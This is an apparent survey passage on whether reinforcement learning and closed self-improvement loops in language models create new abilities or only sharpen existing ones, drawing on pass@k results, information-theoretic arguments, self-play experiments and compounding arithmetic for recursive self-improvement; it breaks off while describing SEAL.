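When a loop raises a model's score, the model may have gained a new ability, or training may only have made it more likely to give good answers that the base model could already produce. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. Average accuracy rises in both cases, so pass@k with a large k distinguishes them better.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

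| | Success on A | Success on B | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | 3% | 72% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve B, so the base model does better with 28 or more attempts per problem. The result changes if we replace B with a harder problem, C, which the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts and the trained model solves 5% of the time. Pass@1 rises by a similar amount, from 2.5% to 32.5%, but pass@64 also rises, from 48% to 98%.

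### The case for sharpening

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and problems with images, and found the first pattern in almost every case. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

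The trained models also solved hardly any problems that the base models had missed. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

Another piece of evidence is weaker. Yue and colleagues took a trained model's answers to two AIME problems and measured their perplexity under the base model (e raised to the average negative log-probability per token). The answers were about as predictable as the base model's own likelier ones. But perplexity averages over every token, and a solution may depend on one unusual step. If a 1,000-token answer has one token with a one-in-a-million probability, the base model will almost never write that answer, yet its perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if the token had been certain.

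Loss of variety explains part of the decline in pass@k, but apparently not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large k.

A small model can learn more than RLVR taught it in these experiments. Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This training, called distillation, raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's.

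### Longer training, and gains that losses hide

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Prolonged reinforcement learning raised pass@k across the whole range, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. It also solved graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must get different colours, at sizes it had not trained on. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, calls *ProRL* the clearest case against the sharpening view.

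Differences in training could explain the conflict. ProRL ran for thousands of steps on many kinds of task. It also penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and reset that copy to a more recent version during training. Such a penalty limits how far the odds of a right answer can rise above those of the reference copy. After a reset, the limit is measured from the newer copy, so the odds on a problem can eventually rise much further.

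The penalty alone is an unlikely explanation. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty without resets, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Longer and more varied training seems a better explanation, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually make a model surpass its base model.

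A falling total can also hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, use the slope of the pass@k formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 - p)^(k-1) times that increase. At p = 1/8 and k = 256, the slope is practically zero because pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. With eight attempts per problem, a single success usually means the problem has already reached this point, and most ordinary RLVR training goes into such problems.

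Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number that it had solved at least once became unsolvable for the trained model in the same number of attempts.

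Some of the change in both directions is due to chance, because an unchanged model can fail a hard problem 256 times in one test and solve it in the next.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Training only on problems with some successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline was larger for problems the model solved more often. It is odd that failures alone help, because the updates only make wrong attempts less likely. Xiong and colleagues had found that training on problems with no successes did harm, but they measured average accuracy, which can fall while the variety of answers increases.

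Chen and colleagues then built a method that gives most weight to problems with no observed successes:

| Test | Base model, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 63.3% |

On the first three tests, the method mostly prevented a loss. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the OlympiadBench score fell by 9.8 points. The gain on AIME 2025 looks like added ability, but it is only three problems out of 30.

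### Results from 2026 that point to extension

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger gain with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many of 256 attempts the current model needed to solve them. A teacher supplied worked solutions to ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it. The model trained on those solutions, then on a wider set of problems with GRPO.

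Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions bring in reasoning that the model did not produce, so this isn't a closed loop. The gain fits the distillation result and suggests that a few dozen examples may be enough if they are close to what the model can already do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise describes distillation and search as changing which attempts a model can learn from, and ordinary RLVR as mainly reweighting the model's own.

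Tool use can also affect whether training adds ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. For some questions, the model needed the result of one search to write the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, it must first identify the director. The base and trained models each made 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The base model solved 77 at least once, and the trained model solved 81.

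That difference comes from five questions gained and one lost, which could easily be chance. Among questions that needed two independent searches, five were also gained and one lost, for a total of ten gained and two lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Each model solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems without tools, a task that was not part of the training.

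Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions. That model solved only 73 of the sequential questions, so exposure to the training questions can't explain the gain. But they found that the reinforcement-learning agent mostly used search strategies the base model already had, and was better at combining what it retrieved. An apparent extension of a model's abilities can therefore come from changing how often it uses behaviours it already had.

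The same result can also support opposite readings. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on grade-school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as evidence that RLVR sharpened existing ability, because the model could already solve nearly every problem at the first checkpoint. Someone who thinks RLVR adds ability could cite the rise in pass@256, although it amounts to three problems out of 128.

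They also planted arithmetic errors in the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from its internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so RLVR didn't noticeably change how the model represented this kind of error. But the first checkpoint had already had 200 training steps, so the test would have missed any earlier change. A model could also learn new ways of solving problems without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

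### What the sharpening theory proves

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening mathematically. In the version it analyses, the base model π₀ scores an answer y to a prompt x by the log-probability it assigns to that answer, log π₀(y|x). The target is y*(x), the most likely complete answer under π₀. A model is sharpened if it gives y*(x) with high probability on nearly all prompts.

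A model can fail to produce its most likely answer even when it picks the most likely word at every step. Suppose an answer starts with the word X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). Ten equally likely continuations follow X, so each complete answer that starts with X has a probability of 0.06. Only one continuation follows Y, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.4. The model picks X as the first word, although the most likely complete answer starts with Y. If training raises that answer's probability above one half, picking the most likely word at every step will always find it.

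The cost of sharpening depends on how often the base model already gives the target answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*(x)|x)

If the target has a probability of 0.1 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000, and almost all of that comes from the last prompt. Huang and colleagues consider methods that sample the same number of answers to every prompt and read off their probabilities. Let ε be the share of prompts on which the sharpened model may fail. They prove that, in the worst case, such a method needs a number of samples that grows roughly as C/ε² times a term for the complexity of the class of models. They also prove that sampling many answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the most likely one comes close to this minimum. A variant that adjusts the number of answers to each prompt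 can do better, because the number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples if the class of models has a helpful structure.

These theorems describe how much computation it takes to reach the base model's preferred answer, but they don't establish whether that answer is right. In practice, it often is right. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most likely of 50 samples improved accuracy for many combinations of model and task.

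The theorems also don't show that every loop only sharpens. They define the target as the answer with the highest probability under the base model, whereas a loop with a proof checker can reward a correct answer that had a very low probability under that model. Their bound applies to sampling from one fixed model. A repeated loop samples from an updated model each time, so training on other problems can make a rare answer common enough to find.

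### Two tests on self-improvement loops

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning on fixed sets of problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) applies the same test to Absolute Zero, in which the model writes its own coding tasks. It compares the 3B and 7B coder models before and after the loop on two programming benchmarks and the AIME. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many.

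But the drop at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of self-made problems protects the model's range better than ordinary RLVR does. It is equally plausible that the tests were too small to tell whether the drop was real. Entropy fell as usual, and the proposer's output stayed more varied than the solver's. When they tried a proposer reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, final accuracy fell by 2%.

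There is a formal argument that self-play can't give any probability to solutions that have zero probability under the base model. This limits very little in practice, because a language model gives some probability to nearly every correct proof and program that fits within its length limit.

Strozzi's experiment is a cleaner test of a repeated loop, because it uses no stronger model and the checker makes no mistakes. The model gets two examples of a text transformation, such as turning full names into initials, and has to write a short program that also works on other inputs. An interpreter runs the program and compares its output with the correct one. In each round, the model attempts new tasks and trains on the programs it wrote that passed.

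The "before the loop" results in the table are for a model already fine-tuned on this kind of task. Each test set has 200 tasks, and the harder set includes programs longer than any in the training tasks.

| Test set | Attempts per task | Before the loop | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

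Strozzi repeated the whole training four times. In every run, the model from before the loop did better than the model from after it on both test sets when each had 64 attempts. With eight attempts, the average gain fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

Meanwhile, the programs in the training data became more varied, with the average number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. Varied training answers evidently don't guarantee that the model will solve a wide range of problems.

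The experiment was small. It used one artificial task and one four-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, with less than 1% as many trainable parameters added. It ran for two rounds, too few to establish where the gains would end. Strozzi deliberately trained each round on new data alone, without the earlier data that helps to preserve rare cases in other experiments. The loop also did not search for problems just beyond the model's reach, unlike Self-Guided Self-Play, which proved theorems that reinforcement learning alone had missed. Strozzi accepts that a different kind of loop might behave differently.

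### Learning to add longer numbers

The clearest case of a loop extending what a model can do comes from very small models. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a model with only 14 million parameters on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. The sums were written backwards, with the units first, so that the model could carry as it went. The loop then had three steps:

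1. The model answers 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than before.
2. It trains on those answers, with no check on whether they are right, together with the earlier data.
3. The length increases by one digit, and the cycle repeats.

The model eventually learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. This works because a model that is reliable at 16 digits is usually right at 17, so its own answers are good enough to learn from. Sampling the original model many times would not be a practical substitute. If it got each of 100 digits right half the time, independently, it would produce a completely correct answer about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

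Harder tasks needed a filter. With sums written in the ordinary order, the unfiltered loop collapsed after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. A model that started with sums of up to 10 digits then stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. When multiplying a 5-digit number by a 6-digit one, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. With both filters, the models went from 5-digit to 9-digit multiplication with near-perfect accuracy. Voting among separately trained models may be safer than voting among samples from one model, because their mistakes are more likely to differ.

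The experimenters supplied the first correct answers and decided how quickly the problems should get harder. Addition also uses the same rule at every digit, and few other subjects have problems that get harder in such even steps. Still, the final model could do 100-digit sums that the starting model could not, even if, as a sceptic could say, it had the rule from the start and only learned to apply it for longer.

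*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a mechanism that would apply more widely, in which making each step more reliable lets a model solve long problems. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. The training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but the model can now solve a problem it practically never solved before.

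### How much pass@k can settle

Even a large number of attempts is a small sample of what a model might write. Pass@256 can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, so it will usually miss an improvement from one in a billion to one in a million. That improvement would still be useful in a loop, because after a few more like it, ordinary sampling would find correct solutions.

Lucky guesses distort the comparison in the other direction. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would get at least one correct answer on 23% of problems with 256 attempts per problem, and on 64% with 1,024. Real models don't guess so evenly, but a base model whose wrong answers vary will get more lucky hits than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Part of a fall in pass@k after training could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses.

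Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning. On AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time, they found sound reasoning from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. They found the same crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So luck probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, though it makes the exact size of the drop on AIME hard to trust.

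A high pass@k also helps in practice only if something can pick out the right answer. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is useful if a proof checker can find the one success, but someone who has to rely on a single answer will get a wrong one 99% of the time. Training that turns a one-in-a-billion success into a reliable one adds a new ability in any practical sense, even if the base model already gave the answer a probability above zero.

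The disagreement is therefore partly about words. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making rare behaviour common from "barrier-crossing discovery", where search, interaction or new information changes the kind of attempts a model makes. On this account, reinforcement learning can contribute to a discovery without being its only cause. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a rough consensus that training sharpens the base model's behaviour where it already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what it can do.

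### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. No person had written those proofs, so the systems could not have copied them. This shows that human demonstrations are not an upper limit on what a language model can produce, at least where a computer can check the result.

The proofs are much weaker evidence of which part of the training or search was responsible. A system may draw on pretraining on human mathematics, reinforcement learning, a very large number of attempts, a proof checker that rejects invalid ones, and sometimes a mathematician who suggests the approach. Success after an enormous search is even compatible with sharpening, since the base model might have had a small chance of finding the same proof on each attempt and succeeded with enough attempts. Testing this would mean giving the base model the same tools, guidance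 and number of attempts as the trained one, on problems whose solutions neither has seen.

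## How a loop without new data can still gain information

A model can learn from a closed loop even though the loop only processes what the model already contains. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The theorem's measure of information leaves out much of what a model can learn, including nearly all of mathematics.

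### What the inequality rules out

Information theory measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. An unknown W with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so the winner of an election with four equally likely candidates has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(W; X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. A poll that narrows the election to two equally likely candidates provides 1 bit.

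Now suppose that some process turns X into Y without any other access to W. The inequality, as stated by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

It holds for every process, however long, and random steps don't help.

Suppose a model's training ended last month and an election was held yesterday. If the polls in the model's training data narrowed four equally likely candidates to two equally likely ones, it has 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the winner. It can write a thousand essays about the campaign, debate itself and train on the best of the results, but it will still have at most 1 bit. It may become more confident in one of the two candidates, but it will be wrong half the time.

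An outside check avoids this limit because Y then also depends on W through the check. If someone who knows the winner marks the model's guesses right or wrong, each mark can supply up to 1 bit of information.

The inequality is much less relevant to mathematics, because in Shannon's theory of information, everything that follows from known facts counts as already known. For example, the factors of 8,633 are fixed, so their entropy is zero even for someone who doesn't know them.

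### What computation adds

Real learners can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quick, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching. Multiplication is still quick when the primes are hundreds of digits long, but no published method for ordinary computers can recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product in a practical amount of time, though nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

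Multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product, so a loop can write its own exercises. It picks two primes, multiplies them, and has the model factor the product. As long as the multiplication is right, the loop has the answer without anyone supplying it. Practice might then teach the model a method. For example, 8,633 is 16 less than 93², so it equals 93² - 4², which is (93 - 4) × (93 + 4). A model that learns to look for such squares can quickly factor many products of two primes that are close together. The method follows from the rules of arithmetic, but the model couldn't use it before.

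Finzi and colleagues also give two primes and their product as an example of data whose order matters. Predicting the product after seeing the primes is easy, but the reverse is hard. In Shannon's theory, the total uncertainty is the same in either order.

In one experiment, some models trained on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others trained on the same games with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position. Models trained on it were later significantly better at judging how far ahead one side was and about equally good at chess puzzles, so they learned more from the same data in a different order.

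### Learnable information

Computation can also produce data with nothing in it to learn. A short program can turn a small key into millions of digits that look random to anyone without the key. Finzi and colleagues therefore introduce a measure called epiplexity, which separates the structure that a learner with limited computing power can pick up from what looks to it like noise. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to self-improvement loops.

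Let X be the data that a loop produces. Consider every model P that stays within a limit C on its parameters and a limit T on its computation, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here |P| is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the model's help. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity, Liu and colleagues' measure of learnable information, and the second is the number of bits that still look random to a learner with those limits.

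Suppose three files each contain a million bits. The first contains coin flips, which no model can predict, so its epiplexity is close to zero and a million bits of noise remain. The second alternates between 0 and 1, so a tiny model predicts everything, and both the epiplexity and the remaining noise are close to zero. The best model for the third takes 50,000 bits to describe and leaves 400,000 bits unexplained. The third file's epiplexity is therefore 50,000 bits, far more than that of the other two, and a loop needs data of this kind.

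Finzi and colleagues produced all three kinds with programs of almost the same length. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result perfectly. Under another, they made no progress. Under a third, their predictions kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was much higher.

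Researchers estimate epiplexity from the training loss by adding up how far the loss at each token is above its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 1 over 1,000 tokens, the estimate is 1,000 bits. The measure includes all kinds of structure, even those that are no use for the task.

### Three conditions for lasting progress

Liu and colleagues argue that a loop keeps improving only if its data contains more learnable information from round to round, and that this requires three things:

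- **Roles of unequal difficulty.** Setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, as with multiplication and factoring. Too large a gap leaves the solver with nothing it can learn, as with the factors of a 600-digit number. As the solver improves, the proposer and the verifier have to improve too, or the problems become trivial.
- **Growing capacity.** A model of fixed size that reasons for a fixed length of time can absorb only so much structure. The loop should therefore add parameters or allow longer reasoning as it goes.
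- **Outside information.** The model should look for documents or other material that bear on its current failures, and build new problems around them. A fixed collection of documents would eventually run out of uses.

The last two conditions change things that the definition of a capability ceiling holds fixed, so they are ways of moving the ceiling. Only the first condition describes progress within a fixed setup.

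Liu and colleagues measured the epiplexity, or learnable information, of coding tasks in the style of Absolute Zero, using solvers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Tasks that asked for a whole program contained more learnable information than tasks that asked for an input or an output. Solvers found more of it as their size increased, up to a point, but the largest found less, perhaps because they memorised the data instead. This complicates the advice to keep adding capacity. The experiments do not test whether meeting the conditions makes a loop last longer.

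Liu and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero's loop for nine rounds with a three-billion-parameter model. The solver's reward rose on every type of task, while the epiplexity of the tasks jumped up and down. For tasks that asked for a program, it was about 77,000 bits in five of the rounds and between 459,000 and 474,000 bits in the other four. They conclude that a rising reward doesn't show that a loop is still producing anything worth learning.

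That conclusion is plausible, but the estimates are weak evidence for it. They fall at two levels with nothing in between, which looks more like an artifact of the measurement than a real change in the tasks. The method makes several passes through the data and uses the one that gives the shortest total description. A small change in the data could shift the choice from an early pass to a later one and greatly increase the estimate. The estimates also don't show learnable information running out, since the last one is the highest.

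A simpler measure gave a clearer warning in another experiment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, fit a small language model to the data from one round and check how much worse it predicts the data from the next. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the distributions of the old and new data and the fit is exact, the difference is

gain = KL(Q₂‖Q₁) + H(Q₂) - H(Q₁)

where H is entropy. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter model. The gain reached zero in the third round, accuracy peaked in the fourth, and a lasting decline began in the ninth. Reward variance, entropy and two measures of variety gave no such warning.

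However, the formula gives a high score to anything unfamiliar, including a round of gibberish. It can also reach zero while the data is still changing if a loss of variety cancels out the first term. It may help detect loops that fail by repeating themselves but be of little use for those that fail in other ways.

### Why imitation alone goes nowhere

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the case against expecting much from closed loops. Suppose a new model R trains on unlimited samples from an old model Q. Its average loss is

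H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

Training can't change the first term, which depends only on the old model. The second term is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best the new model can do is copy the old one exactly. If the old model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, so does an exact copy. With a limited number of samples, the new model drifts away from the old one, but nothing steers the drift toward improvement, and over many rounds it can end in model collapse.

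Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement needs a criterion other than faithful imitation. It doesn't have to come from people, and their examples include the result of a game, the measured speed of a program, a proof checker and a physical experiment. They expect trouble when the same model family both writes and judges the answers, because its judgments can increasingly agree with its answers without the answers becoming more accurate.

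The argument holds for exact imitation, but few of the loops in the literature only imitate. Voting favours the most common answer, and it raised accuracy considerably before it failed. The small addition models also improved by training on their own unchecked answers, but the experimenters guided that loop by lengthening the sums each round. Zenil and colleagues say that a loop without independent checks would count against their thesis if it kept improving across changing subjects, which neither of these loops did.

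A loop can remove nearly all of a model's error even if the share of outside data shrinks toward zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the true distribution, with weight α, and the previous model, with weight 1 - α. Here α is the share of outside data, and each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 - α. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its starting value after 99 rounds and keeps shrinking toward zero. If α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its starting value. The calculation leaves out errors from sampling and imperfect training.

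Zenil and colleagues compared closed and checked loops on the task of continuing a sequence generated by a short hidden program. A closed loop that trained on its own predictions ended with 53.8% accuracy. Loops that could check predictions against the real program reached 99.0% with randomly chosen checks and 100% when they chose the most informative ones. All three systems perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not show which one was right. The comparison is uneven because only the checked loops received new facts about the program.

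### Where the two sides agree

Zenil and colleagues accept that computation can make fixed data more useful, and they too mention factoring, where the answer is implicit in the input but takes work to obtain. They define the information accessible to a learner as the most that any procedure within its computational limits could extract. For example, suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 closed boxes. The boxes together contain 10 bits of information about its location. Someone with time to open only half of them gains 5.5 bits on average, and the rest become accessible with more time. The total never exceeds 10 bits, so this doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

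In one experiment, a transformer and a program search worked from the same 16 observations of each hidden program's output. The transformer, trained to predict the next symbol, continued the sequences with 54.4% accuracy. The search found programs consistent with the observations and averaged their predictions, which reached 74.8%. It used no further observations, but it had the advantage of being told what kind of program to look for.

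Both sides therefore accept the inequality, the value of computation and the need for observation to learn new facts about the world. They disagree mainly about what can act as the judge. Liu and colleagues want one model to set, solve and check problems, with its progress in solving carried over to setting and checking. Zenil and colleagues doubt that such a judge would be independent enough. They differ less in practice, since Liu and colleagues say their approach currently works only where answers are easy to verify.

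### Learning from programs, starting with nothing

A pretrained model already contains a vast amount of human data, so it is hard to tell what a loop has added. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, avoid the problem by starting with random parameters. Their loop has two small models, a generator and a learner:

1. The generator writes short programs in a very simple language, in which every string of instructions runs.
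2. A computer runs the programs, and each one outputs a sequence of bytes.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from those before it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write programs that help the learner.

The generator's reward measures how far training on a program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have moved since halfway through the run. Output the learner has mastered would barely move them, and random bytes would push them in unrelated directions, so both earn little reward. A reward for difficulty would have led the generator to produce random bytes, because nothing is harder to predict.

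Within 512 rounds, the generator wrote programs that produced Fibonacci and quadratic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found neither kind of sequence among 164 million programs drawn at random, as many as the generator would write in about 160,000 rounds.

They then tested the learner on real text, images, sound, music, DNA and code, none of which it had trained on. The loss fell predictably as the amount of computation C increased, following the curve

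loss = E + A × C^(-b)

where E is a floor that more computation can't lower. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. In published results for models that train on real text, the same increase removes about 10% to 20%. This comparison concerns only the rate of improvement. The self-play models start much further behind, and their floor should be higher because they never learn any facts.

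Absolute performance was poor. The table gives the loss in bits per byte for learners with a million parameters. Assigning equal probability to all 256 bytes would give a loss of 8. In the middle column, the generator received the correct set of rewards, but they were assigned to the wrong programs.

| Test data | Self-play | Self-play, rewards shuffled | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
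| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play was far better than training on random programs, but 5.34 bits is a bad score for text. A simple table of how often each character occurs in English would do better, at between 4 and 5 bits, and large language models score below 1. On text, about three quarters of the advantage over random programs remained when the rewards were shuffled, which left the generator with no useful information about which programs helped. Much of the gain on text may therefore come from other parts of the loop, such as reusing and modifying earlier programs. On images, the correct rewards accounted for most of the advantage.

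Self-play also reduced the amount of data needed in later training. A model with 24 million parameters needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish learning when it started from the self-play model, compared with 588 million when it started from random parameters. For sound, it needed 320 million instead of 496 million. The gap in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. These savings are small compared with the self-play run's budget of 34 billion tokens, although one run can serve as the starting point for many models.

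"Zero data" is slightly too strong, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on real text and DNA. They tested only models with fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues in models large enough to be useful.

The researchers explain the results by dividing what a model learns from data into universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and counting, and contingent information, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of a country. Programs can supply unlimited universal structure but not contingent information. This division fits the finding that one model improved on such different kinds of data, though nobody has measured the two parts separately.

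### What rules, computation and the world can supply

Rules, such as those of chess or a formal language, provide a loop with exercises whose answers are certain. Someone has to supply the rules, but they are short, and a loop that has them can score any number of attempts without more data.

A model can gain information by working out the consequences of rules and facts it already has. AlphaZero's skill at chess followed from rules that fit on a page, but working it out took a great many games. Similarly, a language model that has read two people's birth dates in separate documents can work out who is older, even if no document compares them, and then train on the answer. These gains stop when the remaining consequences are too hard for the model to find or too complicated for it to learn.

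Facts such as last quarter's sales figures or a newborn child's name have to come from outside the loop, through a document, a sensor or a person, because neither method can supply them.

Many scientific questions fall between these cases. The laws of physics largely determine how strongly a drug binds to a protein, so enough computation could in principle predict it, but measuring it in a laboratory may be far cheaper. Whether the drug helps patients also depends on facts about their bodies and habits that nobody has recorded, and computation cannot recover those facts from the laws of physics.

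## Loops that change the method of improvement itself

Most of the loops described so far are not recursive in the strict sense, because they improve a model without making the next round more productive. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) classify self-improvement on a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the lowest level, a program only changes its own code, as some computer viruses do. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its task within a fixed method, and its gains shrink. In strong recursive self-improvement, it also gets better at improving. They place nearly all current systems at the weak level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

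### The arithmetic of compounding

Yudkowsky's k, written here as r to avoid confusion with the k in pass@k, is the ratio of each gain to the one before. If the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no maximum, the total gain after n rounds is 10 × (1 - r^n)/(1 - r), or 10n if r is 1.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
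| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.2 | 74.4 | 259.6 | 1,866.9 | none |

At r = 1 the total grows steadily, and above 1 it accelerates.

Short experiments can't distinguish some of these cases. After three rounds, r = 0.9 gives 27.1 points and r = 1 gives 30, a difference that ordinary noise between training runs could hide. The pattern is clearer in Strozzi's gains on the easier tasks, which fell from 7.2 points to 1.9. That drop implies an r of about 0.26 and, if the ratio held, a final total of just under 10 points.

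The value of r depends on how much better the system gets at making improvements and how much harder the next improvement is to find. If a round makes research 30% faster, but each further point takes 50% more work, the gain in the next equal stretch of time is 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87, times the last. So a system can get better at improving itself every round and still level off.

Rounds can also get shorter. If the first round takes a year, and each later round brings the same gain in half the time of the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years. No physical process could keep halving its duration forever, but the example shows why the speed of research matters as well as the size of each gain.

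### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to produce better training data for itself. Their method, SEAL, works as follows when the aim is to learn the contents of a text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. Fine-tuning on the self-edit produces an updated copy of the model.
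3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The loop keeps the self-edits that helped and trains the model to write more like them.

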